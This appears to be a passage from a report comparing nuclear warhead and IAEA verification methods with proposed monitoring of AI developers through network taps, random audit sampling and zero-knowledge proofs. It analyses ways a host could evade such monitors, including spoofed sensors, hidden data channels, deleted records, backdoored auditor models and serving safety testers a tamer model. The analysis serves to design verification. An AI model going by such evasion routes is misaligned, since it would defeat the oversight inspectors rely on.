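Neutrons at 14 MeV interact in much the same way with most heavy nuclei, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape undetected. The Princeton group has looked at adding slower neutrons. In a talk also titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) simulated lowering the plutonium-239 content of a sphere from 93.7% to 81.2%. The simulations used a neutron source tuned to around 0.3 MeV, an energy at which plutonium isotopes respond differently from one another.

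The MIT group based its approach on resonances, the energies at which a nucleus is especially likely to absorb radiation. Each isotope has its own set. In 2016, Kemp and colleagues proposed combining resonance measurements from several angles to test both an object's shape and its isotopes.

One method sends gamma rays through the warhead and then into a foil that contains the same isotopes. If the warhead contains uranium-238, it removes some of the gamma rays at that isotope's resonances, so fewer remain to excite the uranium in the foil. Detectors behind lead shields measure only the gamma rays coming from the foil. The inspector sees the heights of the peaks in the measured spectrum, but these depend on both the warhead and the foil, and only the host knows how thick the foil is. The inspector has to use the same foil when comparing a candidate warhead with the reference.

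*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* describes a test with mock warheads. The genuine one had 3.18 millimetres of depleted uranium between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. In the fake, 5.29 millimetres of lead replaced the uranium and gave almost the same mass per unit of area. The team also tested a version with twice as much uranium against two fakes, one with no uranium and one with half the uranium replaced. They compared the total strength of six uranium peaks and concluded that the method could distinguish genuine items from fakes with high confidence in realistic measurement times.

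This method isn't zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a spectrum that carries some information about the warhead and the foil together. The host can add plates of warhead material in amounts unknown to the inspector, so that even a good estimate would describe the warhead plus the plates. The team left the plates out of the experiment to get a stronger signal.

Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, tried to get both isotopic sensitivity and zero knowledge. They simulated much slower neutrons, with energies of 1 to 10 electronvolts, and a "reciprocal mask" whose thickness along each line through the beam is:

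mask thickness = constant − thickness of plutonium on that line

The plutonium core and the mask together look like a flat plate. In the simulation, about 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish a weapons-grade core from a reactor-grade one. An inspector who knew how many neutrons had entered could still work out an upper limit on the mass. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that the host can make this limit useless. Revealing that a core weighs less than 10 kilograms does no harm if everybody already knows that the critical mass is around 6 kilograms.

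A year later, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) built a simpler version with a plain filter and a single detector, which they describe in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten to represent plutonium-240. The genuine item was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten. Each measurement took about five minutes.

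Two cylinders with the wrong proportions failed immediately. A box with the right materials and the same thickness along the beam passed when the beam hit it head-on, but failed when turned 45 or 90 degrees. An honest copy passed at all three angles. Engel and Danagoulian used a new filter for each angle so that nobody could deduce the shape by comparing readings across angles. They note that two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii would look the same at every angle unless the inspectors also shifted the objects sideways at random.

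The researchers explicitly do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge. It works only on a core that the host has already removed from its warhead. They estimate that a 6.5-centimetre layer of explosive would weaken the neutron beam about a thousandfold. The neutrons came from a large electron accelerator with a 15-metre flight path, which few warhead plants would have.

So far, the experiment with the strongest secrecy is also the most easily fooled about isotopes, while the methods tested with resonances reveal more about the inspected object. The 2018 simulation suggests that a single system could both maintain strong secrecy and detect substituted isotopes, but no published experiment has yet tested any of these methods on a real weapon component.

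### What reviewers at Sandia found

On 3 September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories, where TRIS came from, to discuss the Princeton proposal. One attendee, from Los Alamos, had already taken part in an exercise in which the Princeton team invited people to attack the proposal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the meeting's conclusions.

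The reviewers thought the proposal contained two separate ideas, the inspector's late choice and the preloading. They especially liked the late choice, because it would work with other kinds of detector and would reduce the need to authenticate equipment. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a shorter version of the review, that others had already suggested choosing instruments at random. The reviewers regarded the preloading as a form of template matching, and it has the same basic limitation, that a set of matching items could be all genuine warheads or all empty containers.

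Someone therefore has to establish that the reference is genuine. In one way this is harder than with TRIS, which can store a template and reuse it for years. Here a real reference warhead has to be present at every inspection, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has swapped it in the meantime. The Princeton group accepts this requirement. Philippe and colleagues, who cite the Sandia report, suggest that the host make its preloads from other warheads, so that the reference need not leave joint custody for that purpose. The reviewers proposed drawing several warheads at random from a large missile field and checking them against one another, instead of relying on one.

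Their second worry was that any failed match reveals part of the preload. If the neutron source did not switch on, the inspector would count the bare preload and could subtract it from N(max) to get the secret image. A slightly misaligned warhead would leave a faint outline of its edges. Even errors too small to fail the test could become detectable over many inspections. Suppose misalignment adds 20 bubbles to one detector in every inspection. A single reading has a standard deviation of 71, so it would not show the error. But the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of about 7, so the error would be nearly three standard deviations.

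One solution is to shuffle the detectors before counting, so that the inspector sees how many bubbles each contains but not where it stood. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested this in a note to their 2013 paper. The reviewers later suggested it too, but warned that even the spread of the counts might reveal something.

Glaser and Goldston described another safeguard in March 2015, a few months before the Sandia report. The inspector photographs the detectors after the measurement but doesn't develop the film. The host then examines the detectors alone, and if it finds nothing secret, it lets the inspector count the bubbles and compare them with the photographs. The film prevents the host from altering the result during its private check. But the host can still refuse to release the detectors. The reviewers had already objected that this would weaken the inspector's random choice. Counting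 every refusal as a failed test would fail an honest host whenever a container stood crooked, but if refusals had no consequences, a cheating host could refuse whenever the inspector happened to pair a fake with the wrong preload. The parties would need to limit refusals, much as they would limit unexplained red lights from an information barrier.

The reviewers also wanted evidence that a measurement had taken place. Normally, inspectors would ask to see the machine reject a fake, but here a rejection exposes the preload. Without that test, the host could offer empty containers and detectors already filled to N(max). In later versions of the protocol, both sides monitor the source with their own instruments, and the inspector takes some of the host's detectors home to check their sensitivity. After the measurement, she has some of the used detectors wiped by pressure and exposed again to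 see whether they still work. These checks show that the source and detectors work, but they don't replace a trial with an object that should fail. The reviewers wondered whether the inspector could supply such an object that would reveal nothing when it failed.

Custody of the detectors is also awkward. Until the inspector chooses among them at random, only the host may handle them, because anyone who counted the preloaded bubbles would learn the secret. After choosing, she has to keep them in sight, as with any randomly chosen equipment, so the handover has to be quick and public.

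The reviewers also raised objections about the comparison with cryptography. A computer can repeat a proof thousands of times, but each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and the reviewers doubted that anyone would do many more than tens of measurements per object. A cryptographic proof is also meant to convince only the verifier who takes part, since the verifier could have invented the transcript. In arms control, however, the two states may want to convince everybody else that they did not collude. A host might also occasionally fail a test on purpose to keep others guessing about its arsenal.

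### Records that prove they follow the rules

Verifying a dismantlement agreement also requires tracking warheads between inspections. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" for this. Whenever a state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry to its own secret database and sends the other side a commitment to that entry. Each commitment links to the one before, as in Agentic Witnessing's record, so the state can't alter a warhead's history undetected.

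Each entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof showing, for example, that the warhead moved from one permitted location to another, without naming either. From time to time, the other side can challenge the state to reveal a few old entries and check them against the commitments. The system computes each fingerprint with both an American and a Russian standard, so it remains secure as long as either standard does. Perry's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

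The weak point is the source of the data. The passport would draw on the warhead inventories that the two countries already keep, called DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. Perry argues that each state has good reason to keep its inventory accurate, since an error could mean losing track of a weapon, and that a second, false database would be costly to maintain and foreign intelligence might expose it. This makes large-scale fraud less attractive. However, a state that left ten warheads out of the passport from the start could still produce valid proofs about all the rest.

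The passport and the bubble detectors would therefore complement each other. If seals tie a container to its entry, the passport's records can show that the container has followed the permitted route since its missile was unloaded. The bubble detectors can show that its contents still match the reference.

### Keeping the secret with its owner

Keeping secrets out of the equipment is safer for the host than relying on the equipment to protect them. The inspector can take home and dismantle a detector that has recorded only N(max), which largely removes the dispute over who handles the equipment last. That dispute was a problem for TRIS, AVNG and the UK–Norway device. This solution works only after a successful match, and the host must still protect the secret in its calculations and in the unused preloads. This adds little to the host's burden because it already guards the warhead itself.

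Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe the choice between an information barrier and a zero-knowledge measurement as one between a complicated machine with a simple output and a simple machine with a complicated output. Bubble detectors are easy to understand, but they produce hundreds of numbers, which are free of secrets only if the host aligned everything properly.

Designers of AI auditors face the same choice. An auditor in a trusted execution environment reads the secret and must not leak it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspected developer would run the agreed program on its own computers and send the inspector only the answer and a proof that the program produced it. The inspector checks the proof on her own machine, which never receives the secret. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware or the manufacturer of a secure chip. Unlike the nuclear version, a digital proof has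 no measurement noise to complicate it, and it does not expose half of a secret image if it fails.

### What a proof of AI computation costs

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can cover any computation, but the obstacle has been the time needed to produce one. In 2015, the Sandia reviewers wrote that proving knowledge of a message with a particular hash could take hours or days, though computing the hash is a small task for a computer. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is a great improvement, and faster systems may well have followed, but the model itself can do the same work in seconds.

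Whether this is practical depends on the question. Suppose the weekly check for private messages covers 500 batches of training text and each batch needs one such proof. The proofs would take about 4.6 days if run one after another, which fits within the week. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model ten times as large would need about 46 days, and the company would have to run many machines in parallel. An auditor that explores a codebase and reads dozens of files to answer one question would need far more proofs.

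Proving an entire training run would be more expensive again, because training repeats the model's calculations over an enormous amount of text. The parties could borrow the inspector's late choice. The developer would commit to every step of the run, and the inspector would then pick a few steps for it to prove. If the developer had falsified 5% of the steps, 60 random checks would find at least one of them with a probability of:

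1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A developer that needed to falsify only one step in a million would almost certainly escape detection, so this method works better for rules that are hard to break without falsifying many steps, such as a limit on total computation.

### What the proof leaves open

Lower costs would not solve the problem of judgement. Suppose the agreed model reads a developer's file and has to say whether it shows military use of an AI system. The model answers "no", and the developer proves the following statement:

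there is a file x such that Commit(x) = c and Model(x) = "no"

Here c is the developer's earlier commitment. The statement specifies which file the model read and what it answered, but does not establish that the file contains no military use. The statement is still true and the proof still valid if the developer planted a sentence that misled the model, or if the model has a backdoor.

The developer may also have committed to the wrong file, just as a host could show that ten empty containers were identical. In the nuclear protocol, the physical measurements establish only that two objects match. Inspectors believe that one of them is a warhead because it was on a missile that the host relies on to deter its enemies.

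An inspector of AI could sometimes find a similar reference in the model a company sells access to, because the company has to give its customers one that works. The inspector could send questions as an ordinary customer and ask the company to prove that the weights behind the answers were the same ones it had submitted for safety testing. This would catch a company that had sent the testers a tamer model, unless it could recognise the inspector's questions and answer them with that model. People, or an AI auditor, would still have to judge whether the safety tests included the right questions.

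## IAEA monitoring with no inspector present

Zero-knowledge measurements of warheads have taken place only in laboratories and simulations, whereas the IAEA has left instruments running in civil nuclear plants for decades. Specialists call this unattended monitoring if the instruments record with no inspector in the building, and remote monitoring if they also send their data to the agency. The usual purpose is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has altered or diverted an item since inspectors last measured it. Inspectors do not have to measure the item again as long as the record remains unbroken.

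In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These totals do not show how many radiation instruments run unattended or how many devices transmit their data. The agency wants more of both, and its priorities in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* include wider use of remote monitoring and cameras that record more than visible light.

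### What inspectors leave behind

A surveillance camera in a nuclear plant normally takes a still picture every few minutes, and takes more when something triggers it. Inspectors point cameras at places that nuclear material has to pass through, such as the area above a spent fuel pool. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, reports that the agency had almost finished replacing its cameras with a newer generation.

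Seals protect containers and equipment that nobody needs to open for long periods. A passive seal shows afterwards whether somebody has opened it. Inspectors had to send the older passive seals to headquarters for checking, but they can check the replacement on the spot. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre, for example around a lid, and records the time whenever somebody breaks the loop. The agency had installed its latest electronic seal at eight facilities in four countries. At five facilities it also used a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask inside.

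Other instruments measure the material itself. Neutron and gamma-ray detectors register spent fuel as it passes, while scales and flow meters track gases, liquids and powders. The IAEA's draft plan for monitoring a mixed uranium-plutonium oxide fuel plant that Japan is building relies extensively on unattended instruments.

### The online enrichment monitor

An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium hexafluoride gas. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use around 90%. Inspectors can take samples, but a sample shows only what was in the pipe when it was taken. The online enrichment monitor measures the gas continuously from outside the pipe.

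Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 kiloelectronvolts. A sodium iodide detector counts them, which indicates how much uranium-235 is in that section of pipe. Sensors for pressure and temperature indicate how much uranium there is altogether. In simplified form:

enrichment = k × (R − B) × T ÷ P

Here R is the count rate, B is the background (including uranium stuck to the pipe wall), T is absolute temperature, P is pressure and k is a constant that inspectors determine by calibration. If the net count rate doubles while the pressure and temperature stay the same, the enrichment has doubled. If the pressure doubles too, there is twice as much gas at the same enrichment.

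A plant operator who wanted to hide a higher enrichment could therefore make the pressure sensor read too high without touching the radiation detector, so the sensor needs as much protection as the detector. The monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe, so inspectors have to check that no other pipe bypasses it. They still take samples, and the IAEA uses a system called COMPUCEA to measure enrichment without shipping samples to a laboratory.

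### From a moving cask to an inspector's screen

Ukraine has resumed moving spent fuel from three nuclear power plants to a central store on the Chornobyl site, after suspending the transfers in 2022 because of the war. At the store, the IAEA relies on unattended monitoring with remote data transmission. A transfer from a typical fuel pool to a dry store could proceed as follows (the figures are invented).

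1. The operator tells the agency that a cask holding 24 spent fuel assemblies will leave the pool on Tuesday morning.
2. At 10:42 a neutron detector beside the exit, which normally counts two neutrons a second, starts counting 400. A detector further along the route shows the same rise three minutes later, so the cask is moving outwards.
3. The electronics save the readings and trigger the camera above the exit. It had been taking one picture every ten minutes and now takes one every few seconds.
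4. The camera adds the time and a running number to each picture, then signs, encrypts and stores it. A computer in the plant collects copies from all the instruments and transmits them.
5. At the store, an electronic seal records the time when somebody closes its fibre loop around the cask.
6. The inspector's software checks the signatures and arranges the operator's declaration, the radiation readings, the pictures and the seal's record along one timeline. The inspector looks at the pictures from around 10:42 and either accepts the transfer or queries it.

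Using a camera and a neutron detector together makes cheating much harder than using either alone. A cask full of dummy assemblies would look normal on camera but emit too few neutrons. Someone could imitate the neutron count by carrying a source past the detector, but the camera would show no cask. Neither instrument can identify all 24 assemblies, so the inspectors also rely on measurements they took in the pool before the cask was closed.

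The agency applies the same principle to a whole country. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what the state declares with what its own inspections find and with other material, such as news reports and trade data. Even an instrument that works perfectly can only confirm or contradict a declaration about the place where it is installed.

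### Protecting the record

The operator has the instruments largely to itself between inspections, sometimes for months, so the designers have to assume that somebody will try to interfere. Their main defence is to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible. For a picture, the camera calculates:

signature = Sign(Hash(picture, time, running number), private key)

If someone alters a picture, its signature no longer matches. A deleted picture leaves a gap in the numbering, and an old picture inserted later has the wrong time and number. The private key stays in the camera, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This is better than having both sides of the link share one secret key, because anyone who can check data with a shared key can also forge it.

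Pictures from inside a plant may reveal commercial secrets, so the operator wants them encrypted to stop outsiders from reading them in transit. The inspectors also want encryption, so that the operator cannot study the pictures to find a corner that the camera misses.

A signature cannot reveal tampering that occurs before the instrument signs the data. A cheat could hang a photograph of an undisturbed pool in front of a camera's lens, or cut into the cable that carries the unsigned signal from a neutron detector to its electronics. Designers therefore keep that cable short, enclose it, and put the electronics in a case that shows whether it has been opened. In a well-designed instrument, opening the case also erases the private key, so the intruder cannot use the instrument to sign false data. These measures do not prevent someone from putting a photograph in front of the lens, which is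 one reason to cover the same spot with a second camera or a radiation detector.

Batteries keep the instruments running when the mains power fails. Each instrument also stores its data locally, so a broken connection delays the data but does not lose them. The instruments regularly send status messages on matters such as battery charge, free storage and the condition of the case. Without these messages, an inspector who saw no events for a week could not tell an idle plant from a dead detector. But inspectors often cannot tell a fault from sabotage using status messages alone, since a cable cut by a forklift looks much like one cut deliberately.

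The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time that inspectors relied on them, or more exactly:

availability = 1 − system failures ÷ total number of system uses

It attributes this to spare components, modular design and preventive maintenance. The figure is impressive for equipment that runs in radioactive areas, some of them in a country at war. However, it counts an hour-long failure the same as a month-long one, and it covers only failures that the agency noticed, so a camera that somebody had deceived would count as working.

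To look for weaknesses of that kind, the agency has specialists who did not design an instrument try to defeat it before approving it for routine use. They might attack the case, the software, the cables or the procedure for replacing a battery. Publishing their findings would help an attacker, so outsiders have to take the results largely on trust. The Princeton group, by contrast, published its detector's design. Secrecy is easier for the IAEA because its member states have already accepted it as the inspector. Two rival AI developers would have no such body, and each would probably insist on its own team of attackers.

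### Instruments that others also use

The IAEA and Euratom both have to verify nuclear material in the European Union, so they share equipment in many plants. Separate cameras over the same pool would cost more, take up more space and bring the operator twice as many visits from technicians. The IAEA reports that in the year to June 2025, national and regional authorities helped it by supplying cameras and hardware for joint use and by developing software to review the data.

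This arrangement resembles one in which the host builds the inspector's equipment. The authority that supplies a camera may belong to the state under inspection or depend on its own member states. To reach an independent conclusion, the agency needs to examine the equipment before installation, control its own signing keys and seals, and receive the original data directly. If it received only Euratom's summary of the pictures, it would be checking Euratom's work rather than verifying the fuel itself. Public-key signatures help because both inspectorates can check the same picture and neither can alter it unnoticed.

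Sharing an operator's own instrument is riskier. For example, the operator of an enrichment plant needs the readings from its cylinder scale to run the plant, and the agency would like them too. A small device next to the scale could copy the signal, sign the agency's copy and let the original continue to the control room. The operator could not then change the agency's copy in its own software. But if the scale read 5% too low, both would receive the false reading, and the signature would only prove that the reading came from the scale.

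Inspectors can test the scale with known weights or bring their own scale at unpredictable times. They can also use the fact that uranium does not disappear. An enrichment plant divides its feed into enriched product and depleted tails, and the amounts have to satisfy:

feed = product × (x_p − x_t) ÷ (x_f − x_t)

The x values are the proportions of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. To make 1,000 kilograms of uranium at 4.5%, with tails at 0.25%, a plant needs about 9,220 kilograms of feed and produces about 8,220 kilograms of tails. To hide 100 kilograms of product, an operator would have to understate its weight and also hide about 922 kilograms of feed and 822 kilograms of tails, in cylinders that inspectors may weigh separately. The agency can therefore use an operator's signal without relying on it entirely, as long as it has some measurements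 of its own for comparison.

### What happens after a gap

Sooner or later a seal breaks, a camera fails or a host turns the equipment off. One precaution is to use two systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera on the same store. The IAEA approved such an arrangement for a dry storage facility in Brazil. If a worker accidentally breaks the seal, the camera can show that nobody opened the cask, and the inspectors do not have to start again.

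Continuity of knowledge is lost if both systems fail or if the host withdraws its cooperation. Inspectors then have to re-establish what is there by counting and measuring it. Iran withdrew its cooperation when it removed cameras in stages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Reports Point to Reinstallation of IAEA Surveillance Cameras in Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

How hard it is to check nuclear material depends on where it is. Spent fuel in a pool gives off a faint blue glow (Cherenkov light), which inspectors can observe from above. The IAEA has approved a partly autonomous robot that observes the glow more accurately and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. Fuel in a closed dry cask is much harder to check because opening the cask is expensive and dangerous. Inspectors can measure the radiation outside the cask and compare it with an earlier measurement, but the assemblies in the middle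 contribute little to the reading. Inspectors in Canada have also begun using a laser to map the surface of storage casks, which can help show whether a cask is the one they saw before.

Even with easy access, inspectors can measure nuclear material only so precisely. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can balance its accounts to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 40 kilograms, enough for about five bombs. Cameras and seals matter most in plants like this because inspectors cannot rule out a theft from the accounts alone.

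Re-measurement also establishes what is present now, but little about what happened in the meantime. An enrichment plant could have processed undeclared uranium during a three-week gap and removed the product, leaving the declared stock intact. Inspectors may still find evidence, since nuclear work leaves microscopic particles on surfaces and the removed product exists somewhere. But they now have to search beyond the facility, and they may not know how much material to look for.

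Finland and Sweden plan to enclose their spent fuel in canisters and bury it deep in rock, where re-measuring it will be practically impossible. If a camera fails on the day a canister is buried, nobody will want to dig the canister up to check it. The IAEA and the European Commission have built a first prototype of a system to support verification at the Finnish site in near real time, which could help inspectors find and correct problems while a canister is still above ground.

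### Machine review of surveillance pictures

A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year. At that rate, 1,400 cameras would produce about 74 million, nearly all of which would show nothing happening. Older review software looks for differences between successive pictures, but people walking past, shadows and changes in lighting also create differences, so the inspector has to look at many irrelevant pictures.

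Deep-learning software can instead be trained to pick out the pictures that contain a fuel cask. By June 2025 the IAEA had approved such software for seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says the software substantially reduces inspectors' review time, and has built it into its next-generation review software. With support from the European Commission, it is also adding a second object-detection method and a tool for training new models.

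The agency gives no figure for the time saved and no rates for missed events or false alarms. Missed events matter most, because an inspector can quickly dismiss a picture that the software wrongly flagged but may never look at one it wrongly ignored. If a cask appears in four pictures and the software has an independent 5% chance of missing it in each, the chance of missing it in all four is about 0.0006%. But a dirty lens or a cask of an unfamiliar shape would affect all four pictures, so the true chance could be far closer to 5%, or above it. Approving the software facility by facility makes sense because a model that performs well at one Canadian reactor has learned that reactor's cranes, casks and lighting, which may differ elsewhere.

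In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to discuss its use of AI. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says that AI already makes the review of surveillance footage more efficient and effective. It also concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend a conclusion about whether a state has complied, and that people have to validate its output. Ideas for future work included models that detect unexpected movements and software that predicts when a camera is about to fail. For well-defined tasks, the report favours small models that staff can understand over large general ones.

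The agency's practice follows this advice. It uses narrow image-recognition models on evidence, and has introduced a large language model chatbot for administrative work. The chatbot runs offline on the agency's computers, which keeps confidential data inside. Krawec describes how software ranks articles in the agency's database of public information by likely relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard them by hand. The IAEA's experience with machine review is a limited precedent for an AI auditor that reads code and delivers a verdict, because the agency has not given any model that job.

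### Network taps in a data centre

The nearest equivalent to an IAEA camera in the proposals for AI is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Cankaya, whose proposal for rival states relies mainly on taps, reports that the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has used 60 specialised devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic.

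Each tap would sit where a group of AI servers connects to everything outside the group. For systems that answer users' requests, a group could be as small as a few hundred processors. The tap receives requests, answers, file transfers and maintenance traffic as one stream. It calculates a hash for each batch of data and sends the inspector only the hashes, which serve as commitments. The tap sends no time stamps, because their last digits could conceal a message, so the host and the inspector record when each hash arrives. The host also recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

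The tap cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins. This is deliberate, because interpreting files takes complicated software, which gives attackers more to exploit. The host therefore keeps a list matching hashes to requests and answers. The inspector does not have to trust the list, because the auditing environment described earlier checks the list and the hashes against records she later picks at random.

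Like the agency's cameras, the tap does as little as possible on site and leaves the interpretation for later. This also helps against a host that rehearses its deceptions, because inspectors can re-examine old records with better software. A host that disguises a forbidden computation therefore has to anticipate future methods as well as current ones. A host also gains little by disconnecting a tap, because the stream of hashes would stop, which would alert inspectors much as a missing status message does. To conceal the interruption, the host would have to forge hashes and later produce data to match them.

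The main difference is who keeps the evidence. Once an IAEA picture reaches Vienna, the operator no longer controls it. A data-centre inspector receives only fingerprints of the data, while the host keeps the data itself. If the host deletes an incriminating record, the inspector can show only that it is missing. Cankaya's rule that a missing record counts as a failed check is essential because deletion would otherwise be the best way to cheat.

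Storing all the traffic would be a considerable burden, because a connection running at 100 gigabits a second carries about 1.1 million gigabytes a day. The host could save space by keeping only what it needs to reproduce the traffic, but the reproduction has to be exact or the hashes will not match. The host would have to log the type of processor, the exact model weights, how the work was divided among processors, the software versions and how many requests the system handled together. Only the number of requests handled together normally changes while a model is answering users. The way a computer divides a message into packets can also vary between runs, although Cankaya cites unpublished research in which special networking software produced identical packets every time.

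Somebody could also bypass the tap, just as somebody could avoid an IAEA camera by using a door it doesn't cover. In a data centre, the bypass could be a hidden radio transmitter or a signal in the power line. Cankaya proposes shielding, filters and deliberate interference, and thinks these could realistically reduce hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not to zero. At 1 kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take over 250 years, but the channel could still carry about 20 English words a second, more than enough for the answers of a model secretly doing forbidden work.

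Taps also miss any computer that the host has not declared. Krawec suggests that developers could submit confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre, much as nuclear plants submit itemised lists of their material. She rates this as hard to achieve soon because it would need a central authority with the power to demand them. But without such an inventory, inspectors would not know whether they had tapped every group of servers.

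### What 300 samples can find

Since the auditing environment can examine only a small part of the traffic, the inspector has to draw a random sample. If a proportion p of the records are violations and she examines n of them, the probability of finding at least one violation is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% violation rate and 300 samples, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. The formula assumes that she chooses at random from a complete set of records, that the set is much larger than the sample, and that every check recognises a violation when it meets one. The result depends strongly on how rare the violations are:

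| Records examined | 1 in 100 is a violation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95.0% |

Cankaya points out that the number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the data centre, which is true for a fixed proportion of violations. But a fixed number of violations is easier to hide in a larger data centre. Suppose a host needs 1,000 forbidden answers to plan a cyberattack. In a data centre that handles 100,000 requests a day, these would be 1% of the traffic, and 300 samples would probably catch one. In one that handles 10 million, they would be 0.01%, and the same audit would miss them 97% of the time.

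If the host repeated those 1,000 requests every day and the inspector examined 300 records a day, she would almost certainly find one of the requests within a year. She would probably miss a violation that lasted only one day.

If a check detects only half the violations it examines, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 samples give a 77.8% probability of detecting at least one. Getting back to 95% would take about 600 samples. As with repeated measurements, a larger sample helps only if the failures are random, not if the host has found wording that the software never detects.

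The calculation can also count against an honest host. If faulty disks destroy 1% of its records, an audit of 300 records has a 95.1% chance of including at least one that no longer exists. The host should therefore keep several copies of each record, because a cheating host could also exploit any allowance for lost records.

IAEA inspectors also sample at random, but they can calculate the sample size from the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kilograms. Inspectors who measure 105 containers have a 95% chance of including at least one of those four. Nobody has established a comparable amount for AI, and Cankaya lists as an open question the scale at which hidden use would have serious consequences. Until the parties agree on that scale, they cannot say whether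 300 samples are enough.

### A computation cannot be weighed again

A nuclear inspector can recover from a lost record because the material still exists. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a state that has diverted some has to keep it somewhere. A finished computation may leave nothing behind. If a tap fails for a day, the host can run a forbidden model, use the answers and erase the memory. An electricity meter might show that the processors were busy, but not what they were doing. Training does produce a file, but it fits on a few disks and somebody can copy it.

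The closest thing to re-measurement is a memory challenge, which Cankaya treats as an optional addition to the taps. The inspector's device sends a computer enough random data to fill its memory, then requests randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If the computer replies correctly and quickly, it must be holding the data, so it has no room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. The timing has to be precise enough to reveal a computer fetching the data from its neighbour, and Cankaya says nobody has yet demonstrated that precision from the network. Even a perfect challenge would establish only what the computer contains at the time of the test. It could prevent a hidden model from surviving into the next day, but it could not show what happened on the day the inspectors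 missed.

A gap in AI monitoring is therefore more like a failed camera at the Finnish repository than a failed camera above a fuel pool. The designers would have to work harder to prevent gaps, for instance by installing two taps with separate power supplies. The agreement would also need to specify what happens when both taps fail. One option is for the host to stop the affected servers until the taps work again. As with the auditing clusters, Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

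Records from a data centre are also much more revealing than the IAEA's. An outsider can learn little from a neutron count or a gas pressure, and even a picture of a fuel pool is mostly of commercial interest. The agency can therefore send its data to Vienna, keep them for years and let an inspector look at anything the software flags. In a data centre, the flagged item could be a customer's private message or a page of the developer's source code. This makes human review harder to allow, so the parties would have to rely more on the software's results than the IAEA does.

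## Why hosts accept monitoring and why they withdraw it

Even a camera or network tap that works perfectly is useless if the host never lets it in or later removes it. Engineers can make the equipment safer and more discreet, but the host decides whether to allow it and has to consider much more than its accuracy.

### What a host has to approve

At a sensitive site, several officials usually have to approve a new device, and any one of them can block it. Officials at a warhead plant and a data centre ask different questions about the device, but the questions cover much the same subjects.

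| Subject | At a warhead plant | At a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could its electricity or radiation endanger staff or explosives? | Could it start a fire or disable the cooling? |
| Security | Could it record or transmit a design secret? | Could it leak model weights or give an intruder a way in? |
| Interference with operations | How many escorts and working hours will each inspection need? | Will it slow the processors or delay software updates? |
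| Cost | Who pays for the equipment and for the host's checks on it? | Who pays for those and for lost computing time? |
| Liability | Who pays if an inspection damages a component? | Who compensates customers after an outage or a leak? |
| Legal authority | Who may admit foreign inspectors, and what may they see? | May the company show customers' records, and can the state compel it to? |

Brotz, Waterworth and colleagues (2017), in *Criteria for Comparative Evaluations of Treaty Verification Monitoring Systems*, tried to quantify a host's priorities. The team, which came from American nuclear laboratories and the Pantex plant, stood in for a real host and compared the host's aims two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely different in importance). Showing compliance and protecting information outside the treaty each received 45.5% of the weight, and practical acceptability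 received 9.1%. Cost accounted for only 1.3 percentage points of the total.

The team assumed that this host was complying with the treaty. An honest host cares as much about proof as about secrecy, because it needs equipment that won't falsely indicate a violation.

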